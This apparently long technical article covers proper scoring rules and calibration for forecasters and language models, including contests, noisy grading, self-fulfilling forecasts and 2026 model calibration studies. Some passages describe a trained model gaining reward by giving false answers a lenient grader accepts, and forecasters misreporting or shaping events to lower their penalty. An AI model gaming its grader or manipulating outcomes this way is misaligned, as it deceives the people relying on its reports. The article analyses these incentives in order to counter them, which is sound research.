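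A training program can distort a language model's reward in the same way. Suppose a developer replaces every log reward below −1 with −1, to keep rare large losses from disrupting training. All wrong answers stated with more than about 63% confidence then get the same reward. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns −0.55 on average, while stating 100% earns −0.30. Stating 100% is the best report whenever the chance exceeds one half. The log reward is strictly proper, but with this change it has the same best reports as the linear penalty.

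### Paying in chances of a prize

A forecaster's attitude to risk drops out if only two payments are possible. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, use the score to set her chance of winning a fixed prize. She states q, the outcome becomes known, and the experimenter draws a random number between 0 and 1. She wins if her quadratic penalty is below that number, which happens with probability

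1 − (y − q)².

A stated 90% gives her a 99% chance of the prize if the event happens and a 19% chance if it does not. Her expected utility rises linearly with her overall chance of winning, however she values money. She therefore does best by reporting p, which minimises her expected quadratic penalty.

The method needs a bounded penalty, because a chance of winning cannot fall below zero. For the log loss, one could draw the random number between 0 and 5, so that a penalty of L leaves a chance of 1 − L/5. But a wrong prediction stated with more than 99.3% confidence has a penalty above 5 and no chance of winning, so exaggerating further cannot reduce the chance of winning if the prediction is wrong. A forecaster who believes 99% would win 98.9% of the time by saying so and 99.0% of the time by saying 100%. Restricting q to the range from 0.001 to 0.999 and drawing the number between 0 and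 6.91 removes this problem for beliefs within that range.

Laboratory evidence is mixed. Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink reported in 1999 that lottery payments did not make people neutral to risk and did worse than money. In an early version of their work, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2009), Hossain and Okui gave participants enough information to work out the correct probability and found that reports were closer to it under the lottery than under quadratic payments. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed this result using a separate group of participants for each method. But Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation*, found error rates above 40% when they explained the lottery's incentives clearly. The lottery's good results may therefore be partly due to participants not working out what would pay best.

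A lottery also fails if the forecaster has a stake in the event. Suppose a homeowner believes there is a 10% chance of a flood, and the prize would be worth twice as much to her after a flood. She gives that outcome double weight, so her best report is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. Hossain and Okui cite a proof by Karni and Safra that no scoring rule can elicit the probability when the forecaster has such a stake, unless the experimenter knows her utility function completely.

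If a model were trained with a random reward of 1 or 0, training would favour whichever report makes the 1 more likely, however the size of the reward was later distorted. But for an honest report of 75%, the variance of this reward is about three times that of the ordinary quadratic reward, so training would need roughly three times as many cases to estimate an average reward equally well. Keeping the quadratic reward undistorted would avoid the need for these extra cases.

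### Contests with one winner

Forecasting contests usually rank entrants by a proper score and reward only those at the top. An entrant then wants the best chance of finishing first, and the report that gives her this may not be the one that maximises her expected score. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. One forecaster believes an event has an 80% chance, and another believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she believes has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead and the other still says 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she believes has an 80% chance.

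Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, show that a forecaster who cares about beating a rival as well as about her score should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than she believes. As a result, well-calibrated forecasters can appear overconfident. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) describes this as an incentive to increase the variance of one's score, even if that lowers its expected value. Witkowski and colleagues report that the winner of a 2017 Kaggle contest to predict college basketball games built one model of the games and another of his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

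No fixed method of picking a winner can make honesty strictly best. Witkowski and colleagues prove this by noting that such a contest has only finitely many possible results for an entrant, who can choose among infinitely many reports, so some different reports must do equally well. Their solution is a lottery in which each of n entrants wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) · (own score − average score of the others),

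where the score lies between 0 and 1, such as 1 − (y − q)². Nothing the entrant says affects the others' scores, so subtracting their average leaves her best report unchanged. (Dividing by the total of the scores would not, because the divisor depends on the outcome, as it does in standard GRPO.) In the example, the first forecaster's chance of winning is 50.5% if she honestly says 80% and 49.4% if she says 95%.

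The lottery often gives the prize to someone other than the best forecaster, because no entrant's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, or 2% in a field of 100. If there are many independent events, the organisers can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance then approaches 100% as the number of events grows. Honesty remains optimal if learning about one event would not change the entrants' beliefs about the others. Log scoring is again excluded because it is unbounded.

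Exaggeration does not always harm the organisers. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model by Lichtendahl and others in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They add that better ways of combining forecasts work better with honest reports.

Selecting the best-scoring of many predictors can favour overconfidence even if none of them adjusts its forecasts to win. Suppose 101 predictors forecast ten tosses of a fair coin. One always gives heads a 50% chance, and the other 100 pick 0% or 100% at random for each toss. Over ten tosses, the honest predictor's quadratic penalties add up to 2.5. Each of the others does better if it makes at most two mistakes, which has a 5.5% chance. The chance that at least one of the 100 beats the honest predictor is 99.6%.

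Under log loss, a reckless predictor wins only with a perfect record, and there is a 9% chance that at least one of the 100 has one. Clipping the stated probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999 raises this chance of a reckless win to 66%, because a single error then adds 6.91 to the loss, slightly less than the honest predictor's total of 6.93 over ten tosses. Lengthening the test reduces the chance of a reckless win more than changing the penalty does. Over 100 tosses, the chance that any reckless predictor beats the honest one is less than one in 100,000, even under the quadratic penalty.

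A developer who trains many versions of a model and keeps the one with the best score on a small test set is running a winner-take-all contest. The winning score also tends to overstate that version's quality, because luck helped select it. Scoring the version on new cases gives a fair estimate of its quality, but a better version may already have been discarded.

### Outcomes recorded wrongly

A proper penalty rewards the probability of the recorded outcome. Suppose a share e of the records are wrong, and the errors strike at random. An event with true probability p enters the records as having happened in two ways, correctly with probability (1 − e)p or by mistake with probability e(1 − p). The best report is therefore

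(1 − e)p + e(1 − p).

With e = 2%, the best report is 88.4% when the true probability is 90%, and 97.9% when it is 99.9%. The loss of 1.6 percentage points at 90% hardly matters to most users. At 99.9%, however, the report implies 21 errors in 1,000 cases when there is really only one. The best report never exceeds 98%, however certain the event, so someone who acts only above 99% would never act.

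A test that uses the same kind of records cannot detect the error. On those records, the model that gives 97.9% appears perfectly calibrated, while one that gives the true 99.9% appears overconfident. Giving 99.9% instead of 97.9% raises the expected quadratic penalty by only 0.0004, but raises the expected log loss by 0.044.

If the error rate e in the records is known, the true probability can be calculated from the report r as (r − e)/(1 − 2e). But near certainty, the result is very sensitive to e. A report of 97.9% corresponds to a true probability of 99.9% if the error rate is 2%, and 98.9% if it is 1%, so misjudging the error rate by one percentage point changes the implied chance of being wrong elevenfold, between 0.1% and 1.1%.

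Many grading errors run mostly in one direction. A program that compares answers with a reference text may reject right answers in an unexpected format, while a lenient grader may accept wrong ones. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, and the grader rejects a share u of right answers and accepts a share v of wrong ones. The report with the highest expected reward is then (1 − u)p + v(1 − p). Rejecting 5% of right answers lowers that report from 90% to 85.5%, and accepting 5% of wrong ones raises it from 10% to 14.5%. A lenient grader therefore produces the most overconfidence on questions the model usually gets wrong.

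These formulas assume that the error rates do not depend on what the predictor does. A language model that chooses its own answers can sometimes increase the errors that favour it. Under RLCR, the expected reward with an honest confidence is the square of the chance of being right. If the grader makes mistakes, the reward depends instead on the chance of being marked right. An accurately graded answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average with a stated confidence of 60%. A false answer that the grader accepts 90% of the time earns an average of 0.81 with a stated confidence of 90%.

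The model would then accurately state the probability of persuading the grader. Random grading errors add noise to the training signal, but the better answer still earns more reward on average if the errors affect all answers equally and are rarer than correct judgments. Errors that the model can cause may give the worse answer more reward. The formula for recovering p does not help with these errors, because no single error rate applies to every answer. Hiding the stated confidence from the grader removes one source of these errors, since a grader who reads "99%" may check less carefully. Developers can also have careful people re-grade a sample of the answers and look for errors that become more common during training.

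### Forecasts that change the outcome

A public forecast that a bank will fail can cause the failure by leading depositors to withdraw their money. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy's 1956 paper excluded such cases by explicitly assuming that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event, and that most later work assumes at least that the forecast does not influence it.

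*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that a forecast doesn't affect the event. Let f(q) be the probability of the event after the forecaster reports q. A forecast is self-fulfilling if f(q) = q, meaning that it is accurate once people have reacted to it. The paper treats a forecast as honest if it is self-fulfilling.

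More than one forecast may be self-fulfilling. Suppose a bank run has a 50% chance if the forecaster says 50%, and a 99% chance if she says 99%. Both reports are honest, but the 99% report has a much lower expected penalty.

| Self-fulfilling forecast | Expected quadratic penalty | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.06 |

An honest forecaster's expected penalty measures how uncertain the event is. Usually she cannot control this uncertainty, so it does not affect her choice of report. Here she can make the event almost certain by announcing it, and every strictly proper rule that treats the two outcomes alike rewards her for doing so. A forecaster who cares only about her score would choose the near-certain bank run.

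Honesty itself can also fail. In another example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper publishes the forecast, and the chance of a bank run is

f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9).

The self-fulfilling forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. An honest report of 90% has an expected quadratic penalty of 0.09, but reporting 100% has the lowest expected penalty, 0.054, even though the true chance is then 94.6%. Under the log loss, the best report is about 97%, and the true chance is then about 94%.

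A short calculation shows where the exaggeration comes from. With f(q) in place of p, setting the derivative of the expected quadratic penalty to zero gives

q − f(q) = f′(q) · (q − ½),

where f′(q) is the forecast's influence, the rate at which the true probability moves with the stated one. For the log loss the condition is

q − f(q) = f′(q) · q(1 − q) · ln(q/(1 − q)).

The left side is the misstatement. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or the report is 50%, though for the log loss it also approaches zero as the report approaches 0 or 1. The best report is too extreme when a higher forecast makes the event more likely, and too close to 50% when a higher forecast makes it less likely, as when a flood warning leads people to strengthen a dam. The table shows the misstatement for an influence of 0.2, which means that raising the forecast by ten points raises the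 true probability by two.

| Best report | Misstatement, quadratic | Misstatement, log |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 points | 1.9 points |
| 75% | 5.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 90% | 8.0 points | 4.0 points |
| 99% | 9.8 points | 0.9 points |

Near certainty, the log loss encourages much less exaggeration than the quadratic penalty, because it penalises even a small exaggeration heavily. Suppose the self-fulfilling forecast is 90% and the influence is 0.2 throughout. The best report under the quadratic penalty is then 100%, which makes the true chance 92%. Under the log loss, the best report is 94%, which makes the true chance 91%.

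Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such misstatements are typical. For any strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which the only self-fulfilling forecast is not the best report. For a function f drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, the best report is almost never self-fulfilling unless it lies at the very edge of the range. In their simulations of 948 random cases with five possible outcomes under the quadratic score, the distance between the reported and true probabilities (the square root of the summed squared differences) averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. The simulations don't measure how strongly real forecasts influence events.

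### Remedies for influential forecasts

For yes-or-no events, a special scoring rule can make the misstatement as small as one likes, provided the forecast's influence on the event has a known limit. But the stakes, meaning the penalty for a small misstatement, then vary greatly between forecasts. If the influence is at most 0.5 and the target for the error, measured as a distance in the same way, is 0.01, the rule constructed by Oesterheld and colleagues penalises a small misstatement near 2/3 about 360 times as heavily as one near 1/2. They prove that the stakes vary exponentially under any rule this precise, and suggest that a model trained on theirs may predict much worse where the stakes are low. Their rule also favours either the highest or the lowest of several self-fulfilling forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

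Another approach keeps an ordinary penalty but changes how the forecaster learns. After each forecast, the program treats the resulting probability as fixed and moves the next forecast towards it. In the newspaper example, a first forecast of 50% leads to a true chance of 47.6%, and later forecasts fall to 10%. A first forecast of 65% leads to a true chance of 66%, and later forecasts rise to 90%. Both endpoints are honest forecasts. The starting forecast determines which one the program reaches, and the method doesn't favour the more predictable outcome or the one that is better for the bank.

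A differentiated loss works this way if the program treats each recorded outcome as given, because the slope then ignores any effect of the forecast q on the outcome y. Reinforcement learning on published forecasts may not work this way. If publishing forecasts of 99% tends to make events more predictable, those forecasts earn higher rewards, and the algorithm reinforces them even if the model doesn't represent that influence. Training on questions whose outcomes are already settled avoids the problem, because no forecast can change them.

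Prediction markets provide similar protection. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when each trader has little weight in the market, the equilibrium price is close to a self-fulfilling forecast. A small trader gains little by trying to influence the event, so she focuses on predicting it.

Influence is hardest to avoid when a forecast is meant to guide a decision. Suppose an adviser knows that treatment A works 60% of the time and treatment B 10% of the time. The client will use the treatment with the higher forecast and score only that forecast. Honest advice leads the client to choose A, with an expected quadratic penalty of 0.24. If the adviser instead says that A works 5% of the time, the client chooses B, and the adviser's honest 10% for B has an expected penalty of only 0.09. The false forecast for A is never scored. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a proposal by Chen and others that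 the client sometimes choose at random. Each forecast then has some chance of being scored, and giving more weight to rarely scored forecasts can restore the incentive for honesty, but the client has to be willing to use the worse treatment occasionally.

Another possibility is to add audits, as Chan (2022) does in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, to a model in which forecasts can influence the event they predict. Strictly proper rules do not deter manipulation of the event in this model, but Chan constructs a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive for it.

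The most direct remedy is to score only forecasts that nobody has read. Armstrong and O'Rorke discussed such designs in 2017 for an "oracle", an AI system that only answers questions. A program could seal a random 1% of the forecasts until their outcomes are known, score those, and deliver the other 99% unscored. A sealed forecast cannot influence the event through its readers, so an ordinary proper penalty favours honesty again.

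A system scored only on sealed forecasts learns to predict what happens when nobody reads them. If there is a 30% chance of a bank run without a published warning, 30% is the right sealed forecast. Publishing that forecast may raise the chance to 40%, or lower it to 5% if the central bank steps in. The forecast is still useful to someone deciding whether to intervene, but it no longer gives the probability of a run. If only one forecast in a hundred is scored, collecting the same number of scores also takes a hundred times as many questions, and the user gets no forecast whenever the program seals one. Scored forecasts must stay hidden from everyone until the outcome is known, or the system regains its incentive to influence the event.

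## Whether stated probabilities match frequencies in costly cases

Even if the honest report earns the most reward, a trained model may not give it. Training can stop too early or teach good reports only for the kinds of question in the training data. This miscalibration may be small on average and still do great harm to a user who relies on confidences of 99% or more, where an error of one percentage point can mean ten times as many failures as the stated confidence implies.

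### When a low loss implies calibration

Under a strictly proper penalty, a model with the lowest possible average penalty would state the true probability in every case. Training ends far from that point, yet many trained networks are well calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) explains how this can happen by considering simple adjustments to a model's outputs, such as replacing every 95% with 80%. Under a strictly proper penalty, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its average penalty.

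Suppose a model assigns 95% to a set of cases and 80% of them come true. The best single report for those cases is 80%, so replacing 95% with 80% lowers the penalty. If 95% of them come true, 95% is the best single report, and replacing it with any other number raises the penalty. Even then, the penalty may be far above the lowest possible, because a better model might distinguish between cases to which this one assigns the same probability.

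Logistic regression, which applies the sigmoid function to a weighted sum of the inputs, can fail this condition even at its lowest achievable log loss. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with one input, x. Half the cases are negative and spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half are positive and spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of a positive case is 0% below −1, 50% from −1 to 1, and 100% above 1. A sigmoid curve cannot match these steps. The best-fitting one rises from about 19% at x = −1 to about 81% at x = 1, so whenever the predicted probability is in that range, the true frequency is 50%. Replacing all those predictions with 50% would lower the loss, but logistic regression cannot represent the resulting function.

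A deep network can learn to adjust its own stated probabilities, because a few extra layers are enough to compute the adjustment. If training has continued until no simple adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss much, the network should be close to calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation of calibration in real networks, and prove a precise version for idealised training methods.

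The paper also proves a result for models that are only nearly calibrated. It uses the smooth calibration error, which avoids ECE's sharp boundaries between groups. The square of this error is at most the amount by which the best smooth adjustment to the forecasts would lower the average quadratic penalty. So if no such adjustment lowers the penalty by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01. An error of that size is negligible for a forecast of 60%, but if a forecast of 99.9% is too high by 0.01, the event fails to happen 1.1% of the time instead of 0.1%, or eleven times as often as forecast.

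### Networks that became overconfident

Training on log loss does not always produce calibrated networks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a five-layer image classifier of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy.

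Guo and colleagues argue that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can keep lowering the log loss on them by becoming more confident. In one training run, the log loss on test images rose while the error rate fell from 29% to 27%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have continued training. Expected calibration error (ECE) also grew with the depth and width of the network, though Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown why.

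The 2023 theorem is consistent with these results because its condition concerns the loss on new cases. The 2017 networks trained repeatedly on small datasets until they fit them almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images. Later models train on far larger datasets, and language models often train on each text only once, so a low training loss usually means a low loss on new text too. Błasiok and colleagues cite several studies since 2020 that found such models well calibrated. But these findings concern the probabilities a model computes while it trains on a proper loss, and later training on a correctness reward does not penalize overconfidence.

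### What an average score hides

The Murphy decomposition splits the average quadratic penalty into miscalibration, minus separation, plus base uncertainty, and can show what is wrong with a set of forecasts. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list open problems in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to state a probability for each. The model then attempted them. After Khaitan and colleagues removed problems that were unclear or already solved, 87 remained.

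| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's stated probabilities implied about 54 solved problems, but it solved 9. With these groups, the three terms are 0.267 for miscalibration, 0.010 for separation and 0.093 for base uncertainty, so the penalty is 0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093 = 0.350. (Khaitan and colleagues report 0.351, calculated without grouping.) Miscalibration accounts for most of the penalty, and simply relabelling the probabilities could remove most of it. The probabilities still ranked solved problems above unsolved ones more often than chance would, with an AUROC of 0.71.

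The result probably exaggerates the model's overconfidence about open problems in general, because the model chose the problems itself. A list of problems that a model rates above 50% will include many it overrated and leave out those it underrated.

A low quadratic penalty does not prove good calibration either. In July 2026, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and one human volunteer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right with a penalty of 0.103. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, got 70.5% right with a penalty of 0.105. Base uncertainty is 0.143 for the model and 0.208 for the volunteer, so separation must have exceeded miscalibration by 0.040 for the model and 0.103 for the volunteer. The volunteer's confidence was therefore much more informative, even though the two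 penalties are almost equal.

ECE measures only miscalibration, but it barely responds to errors near certainty. Suppose a system makes 1,000 forecasts at 99.9% and 10 are wrong, instead of the expected 1. Its ECE is only 0.009, and falls to 0.0009 if the system also makes 9,000 calibrated forecasts at lower confidences. A user who gains 1 point from a right answer and loses 999 from a wrong one has a threshold of 99.9%. She would break even on the 1,000 forecasts if they were calibrated, but with 10 errors she loses 9,000 points.

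Wide confidence groups can completely hide overconfidence in near-certain forecasts. Many studies put everything from 90% to 100% in one group. If a system states 99.9% in 500 cases and 92.1% in another 500, and is right 96% of the time in both, the group's average confidence and accuracy are both 96%. The group therefore adds nothing to the ECE, even though the system made 20 errors in the 500 forecasts at 99.9%, a confidence that implies an average of one error per 1,000 forecasts.

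For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues mention the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any group. It is very sensitive to small groups. For the open mathematical problems it would be 0.90, because of one problem that the model failed to solve after stating 90%. It also measures gaps in percentage points, so a harmless five-point gap at 50% would rank above a tenfold excess of errors at 99.9%. Adding up the stated chances of error and comparing the total with the number of actual errors is a better check at the extremes.

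### How many cases a claim of 99.9% needs

If a system's true accuracy is 99.9%, the chance that it makes no errors in n independent cases is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 2,995. About 3,000 error-free cases therefore support, at 95% confidence, the claim that accuracy is above 99.9%. If the system makes one error in the test, the number of cases needed rises by more than half.

| Claimed accuracy | Cases needed with no errors | Cases needed with one error |
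|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,740 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,400 |

A system with a true accuracy of exactly 99.9% barely meets the claim and has only a 5% chance of passing the error-free test. The chance rises to 74% if the true accuracy is 99.99%.

The numbers in the table include only forecasts made at the claimed confidence. If a system states 99.9% for one answer in 20, a developer has to collect about 60,000 answers to get 3,000 at that confidence. The grading must also be more reliable than the system, since a grader who wrongly rejects one right answer in 1,000 will report about three errors in 3,000 correct answers. The cases must also be independent. A single misunderstanding can cause a hundred errors at once, so 3,000 questions about the same few documents provide much less evidence than 3,000 unrelated ones.

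Rare and severe outcomes may never provide enough cases to check whether stated probabilities match frequencies. Suppose a system says each day that a chemical plant has a 0.1% chance of a serious accident. One plant provides 365 forecasts a year, so it would take eight years without an accident to show that the chance is no higher. Pooling 100 plants would shorten this to a month, but only if the system misjudges them all in the same way. Training is limited by the same shortage, because ten thousand past forecasts would include only about ten accidents from which the model could learn what distinguishes a dangerous day. No penalty can supply the missing examples. A stated 0.01% for an event with few precedents is therefore mostly an extrapolation from more ordinary cases.

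### Frontier models in 2026

Recent studies show that the same model can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (August 2026) found GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence almost exactly right on average. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found the same model far too confident when it answered questions from evidence. The later GPT-6 Sol was overconfident in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) but underconfident on questions about satellite data in *EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

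| Model | Task | Confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Detecting AI-generated portraits | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Answering questions from evidence | about +16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Solving open mathematical problems | +51 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Calculating land changes from satellite data | −6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Mapping land changes from satellite images | −3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | Judging whether a text contains hallucinations | +16 |

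The studies used different methods to elicit confidence, so small differences between rows mean little. But no single correction could fix the stated probabilities in all six rows. The study of hallucination detection also concludes that calibration depends more on the dataset than on the model.

Zhang and colleagues found that current models use the same scale differently. They gave twelve models decades of raw satellite records from 56 sites and asked each of 238 questions three times. Some questions required only a calculation from recorded variables, while others required mapping changes from images. The table covers six of the models and omits cases where a model declined to answer.

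| Model | Share of answers stated at 90% or more | Accuracy of those answers | Calculation: confidence, accuracy | Mapping: confidence, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.9% | 100% | 71%, 94.2% | 63%, 78.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.4% | 98.9% | 88%, 94.9% | 82%, 87.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 54.6% | 97.6% | 90%, 94.5% | 84%, 88.6% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 41.3% | 96.4% | 88%, 93.9% | 77%, 80.4% |
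| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.1% | 84.9% | 94%, 91.8% | 91%, 66.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.4% | 84.8% | 89%, 82.5% | 82%, 55.0% |

A user who accepts only answers stated at 90% confidence or more would reject almost everything from Claude Opus 5.5, including many right answers. With Gemini 3 Flash, one in seven of the accepted answers would be wrong. Opus gave only about 13 answers at this confidence, all of them correct, and by the calculation above, 13 error-free cases are compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. GPT-6 Astra gave about 270, three of them wrong, which is still too few to test a claim of 99.9%.

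Models also differ widely in how often they make confident errors. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text. Opus 5.5 named the wrong person with a stated confidence of 80% or more in 0.4% of its answers, GPT-6.1 Sol in 1.3%, Gemini 4 Argon in 3.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 5.1%. DeepSeek's average stated confidence was 43%, but it was right only 5% of the time.

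Newer models are often, but not always, better calibrated. In the portrait study, most models tested in June were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while all those tested in July stated confidence within six points of their accuracy. In ConfidenceBench, however, the recent Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a quadratic penalty of 0.367, about twice the penalty for guessing at random and always stating 25%. Reasoning before answering seems to improve calibration. On the factual questions of SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.32 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning and 0.20 with it, at almost the same accuracy.

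### New kinds of question

Models trained for calibration have the same difficulty. After training with RLCR or the log reward in *Rewarding Doubt*, models had much larger calibration errors on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones, although they still separated right answers from wrong ones better than before training. Training seems to teach some general ability to recognise doubtful answers, but how closely stated probabilities match frequencies seems to depend more on the particular questions.

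The satellite questions show why stated confidence doesn't transfer reliably from one type of question to another. All twelve models stated lower confidence on mapping questions than on calculations, so their confidence reflected some of the extra difficulty. But Gemini 3 Flash's confidence fell by only 3 points, while its accuracy fell by 26.

A change in the data can be harder to notice than a change of subject. Zhang and colleagues altered one satellite's readings, usually by up to 20%, as if the instrument had drifted. Other satellites' readings would have revealed the change. Among questions that a model had answered correctly all three times, 53.5% of the answers became wrong. To stay calibrated on those questions, the models would have had to lower their confidence from near 100% to below 50%. A test on intact data does not show whether they would.

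### Calibration within subgroups

A system can be calibrated overall but not for some of its users. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 900 right. If 800 of the questions are in English and it gets 95% of those right, it gets only 70% of the 200 in other languages right. Users who write in those languages see three times as many errors as the stated confidence implies.

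Multicalibration requires a system to be calibrated within each of many subgroups, which may overlap. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and researchers have since applied it to fairness. One way to achieve it is to find a subgroup and a stated confidence that differs from the observed frequency, move those forecasts to that frequency, and repeat. In the example, the forecasts for English would move to 95% and the others to 70%.

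Each correction lowers the average quadratic penalty by the share of cases it affects times the square of the gap. The two corrections here lower it by 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.01. The penalty cannot fall below zero, so the process must end if it corrects only gaps and subgroups above some minimum size. The corrections therefore both lower the penalty and improve calibration within subgroups, as long as the developer has listed the subgroups that matter.

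The corrections need data from every subgroup at every level of confidence. To support a claim of 99.9% in each of ten subgroups, a developer needs 30,000 error-free cases, instead of 3,000 for a single group. With less data, the developer will find gaps that are due to chance and adjust forecasts that were already right.

### Users with unknown thresholds

Forecasters often do not know what decisions people will base on their forecasts. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023), in *U-Calibration*, ask when such forecasts are safe for every user to follow. They compare these forecasts with a constant forecast of the base rate. A user's regret is how much worse she does by following the actual forecasts than she would have done by following the constant one.

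A system can score well under one proper rule and still leave some users with high regret. Suppose it states 94% for 500 answers, of which 80% are right, and 60% for another 500, of which 60% are right. Its average quadratic penalty is 0.2098, slightly lower than the 0.21 it would get by stating the base rate of 70% every time. But a user who gains 1 point from each right answer she accepts and loses 9 from each wrong one has a threshold of 90%, so she accepts the first 500. She gains 400 points and loses 900, a net loss of 500. If the system had always stated 70%, she would have accepted no answers and avoided this loss.

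Perfectly calibrated forecasts protect every user, because 94% of the answers stated at 94% are right. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a weaker property is enough. They define the U-calibration error as the largest regret under any bounded proper scoring rule. If this error grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, each user's average regret shrinks towards zero, whatever her threshold. Checking only the rules with V-shaped curves, each of which represents a single threshold, is enough to estimate the error within a factor of two.

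U-calibration is also easier to achieve than ordinary calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues give a method that learns from each outcome before making the next forecast. Its total U-calibration error after T forecasts grows in proportion to √T, even for the most unfavourable sequence of outcomes. With any method, ordinary calibration error grows at least as fast as T^0.528 in the worst case.

The guarantee is weak for users with extreme thresholds, because it applies to losses on a fixed scale. If a user's threshold is 99.9% and a wrong answer loses her 1 unit, a right answer gains her only about 0.001 units. After a million forecasts, a regret of √1,000,000 = 1,000 units would cancel the gains from about a million right answers. Regret is also measured against a forecaster who cannot tell any two cases apart, so low regret does not mean the forecasts are useful.

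### A procedure for a costly use

Someone who knows which decision the stated probabilities will inform can do better than rely on a guarantee for all users. Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers. Each human check costs $2, and each wrong answer that reaches a customer costs $200.

1. Fix the threshold from the costs. Sending an answer unchecked is cheaper if its chance of being wrong is below 2/200, or 1%, so the threshold is 99%. This shows which stated confidences have to be accurate and how much data the test needs. A threshold of 99.9% would require ten times as many cases.

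2. Test near the threshold, on questions from real customers. Calibration on other questions is poor evidence, as the results above show, and a test of all high-confidence answers together can hide losses. Suppose 900 answers stated at 99.9% are all right, while 100 stated at 99% include five errors. Accuracy is 99.5% overall, but sending those 100 answers unchecked costs $1,000, while checking them would cost $200. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show that grading a random sample at each level of confidence gives a valid estimate of accuracy even if the confidences are miscalibrated. Sampling each level in proportion to its size works well for overall accuracy, but the company should take extra cases near 99%, where its decision changes. People should do the grading. When Choi and colleagues calculated how many human labels a second language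 model would save as a judge, it saved any in only 6 of 56 pairings on one benchmark and in none on another.

3. Recalibrate on data kept apart from training. A common method is temperature scaling, which divides the log odds of each confidence by a number T chosen to minimise log loss on the held-out cases. With T = 1.5, a stated 99.9% becomes 99.0% and a stated 90% becomes 81%. One number is easy to estimate, but it may correct the top of the scale while spoiling the middle, so the company should check the result near its threshold on further cases. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that separate temperatures for different classes or regions need more data and may overfit. Temperature scaling also leaves the order of the confidences unchanged, so it cannot help a model that fails to separate right answers from wrong ones. The correction assumes that future questions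 resemble the held-out ones, and the company has to repeat it when the model or its customers change.

4. Cap the confidence where the data run out. If the company has graded 600 answers at the top of the scale and found no errors, they support an accuracy of 99.5% at 95% confidence. It should then treat every higher statement as 99.5%. This may understate the model's accuracy, but an unnecessary check costs $2 and an error costs $200. The capped answers are still above the company's threshold, so it can send them unchecked. If a wrong answer cost $20,000, the threshold would be 99.99%, and the company would have to check every answer until it had about 30,000 error-free cases.
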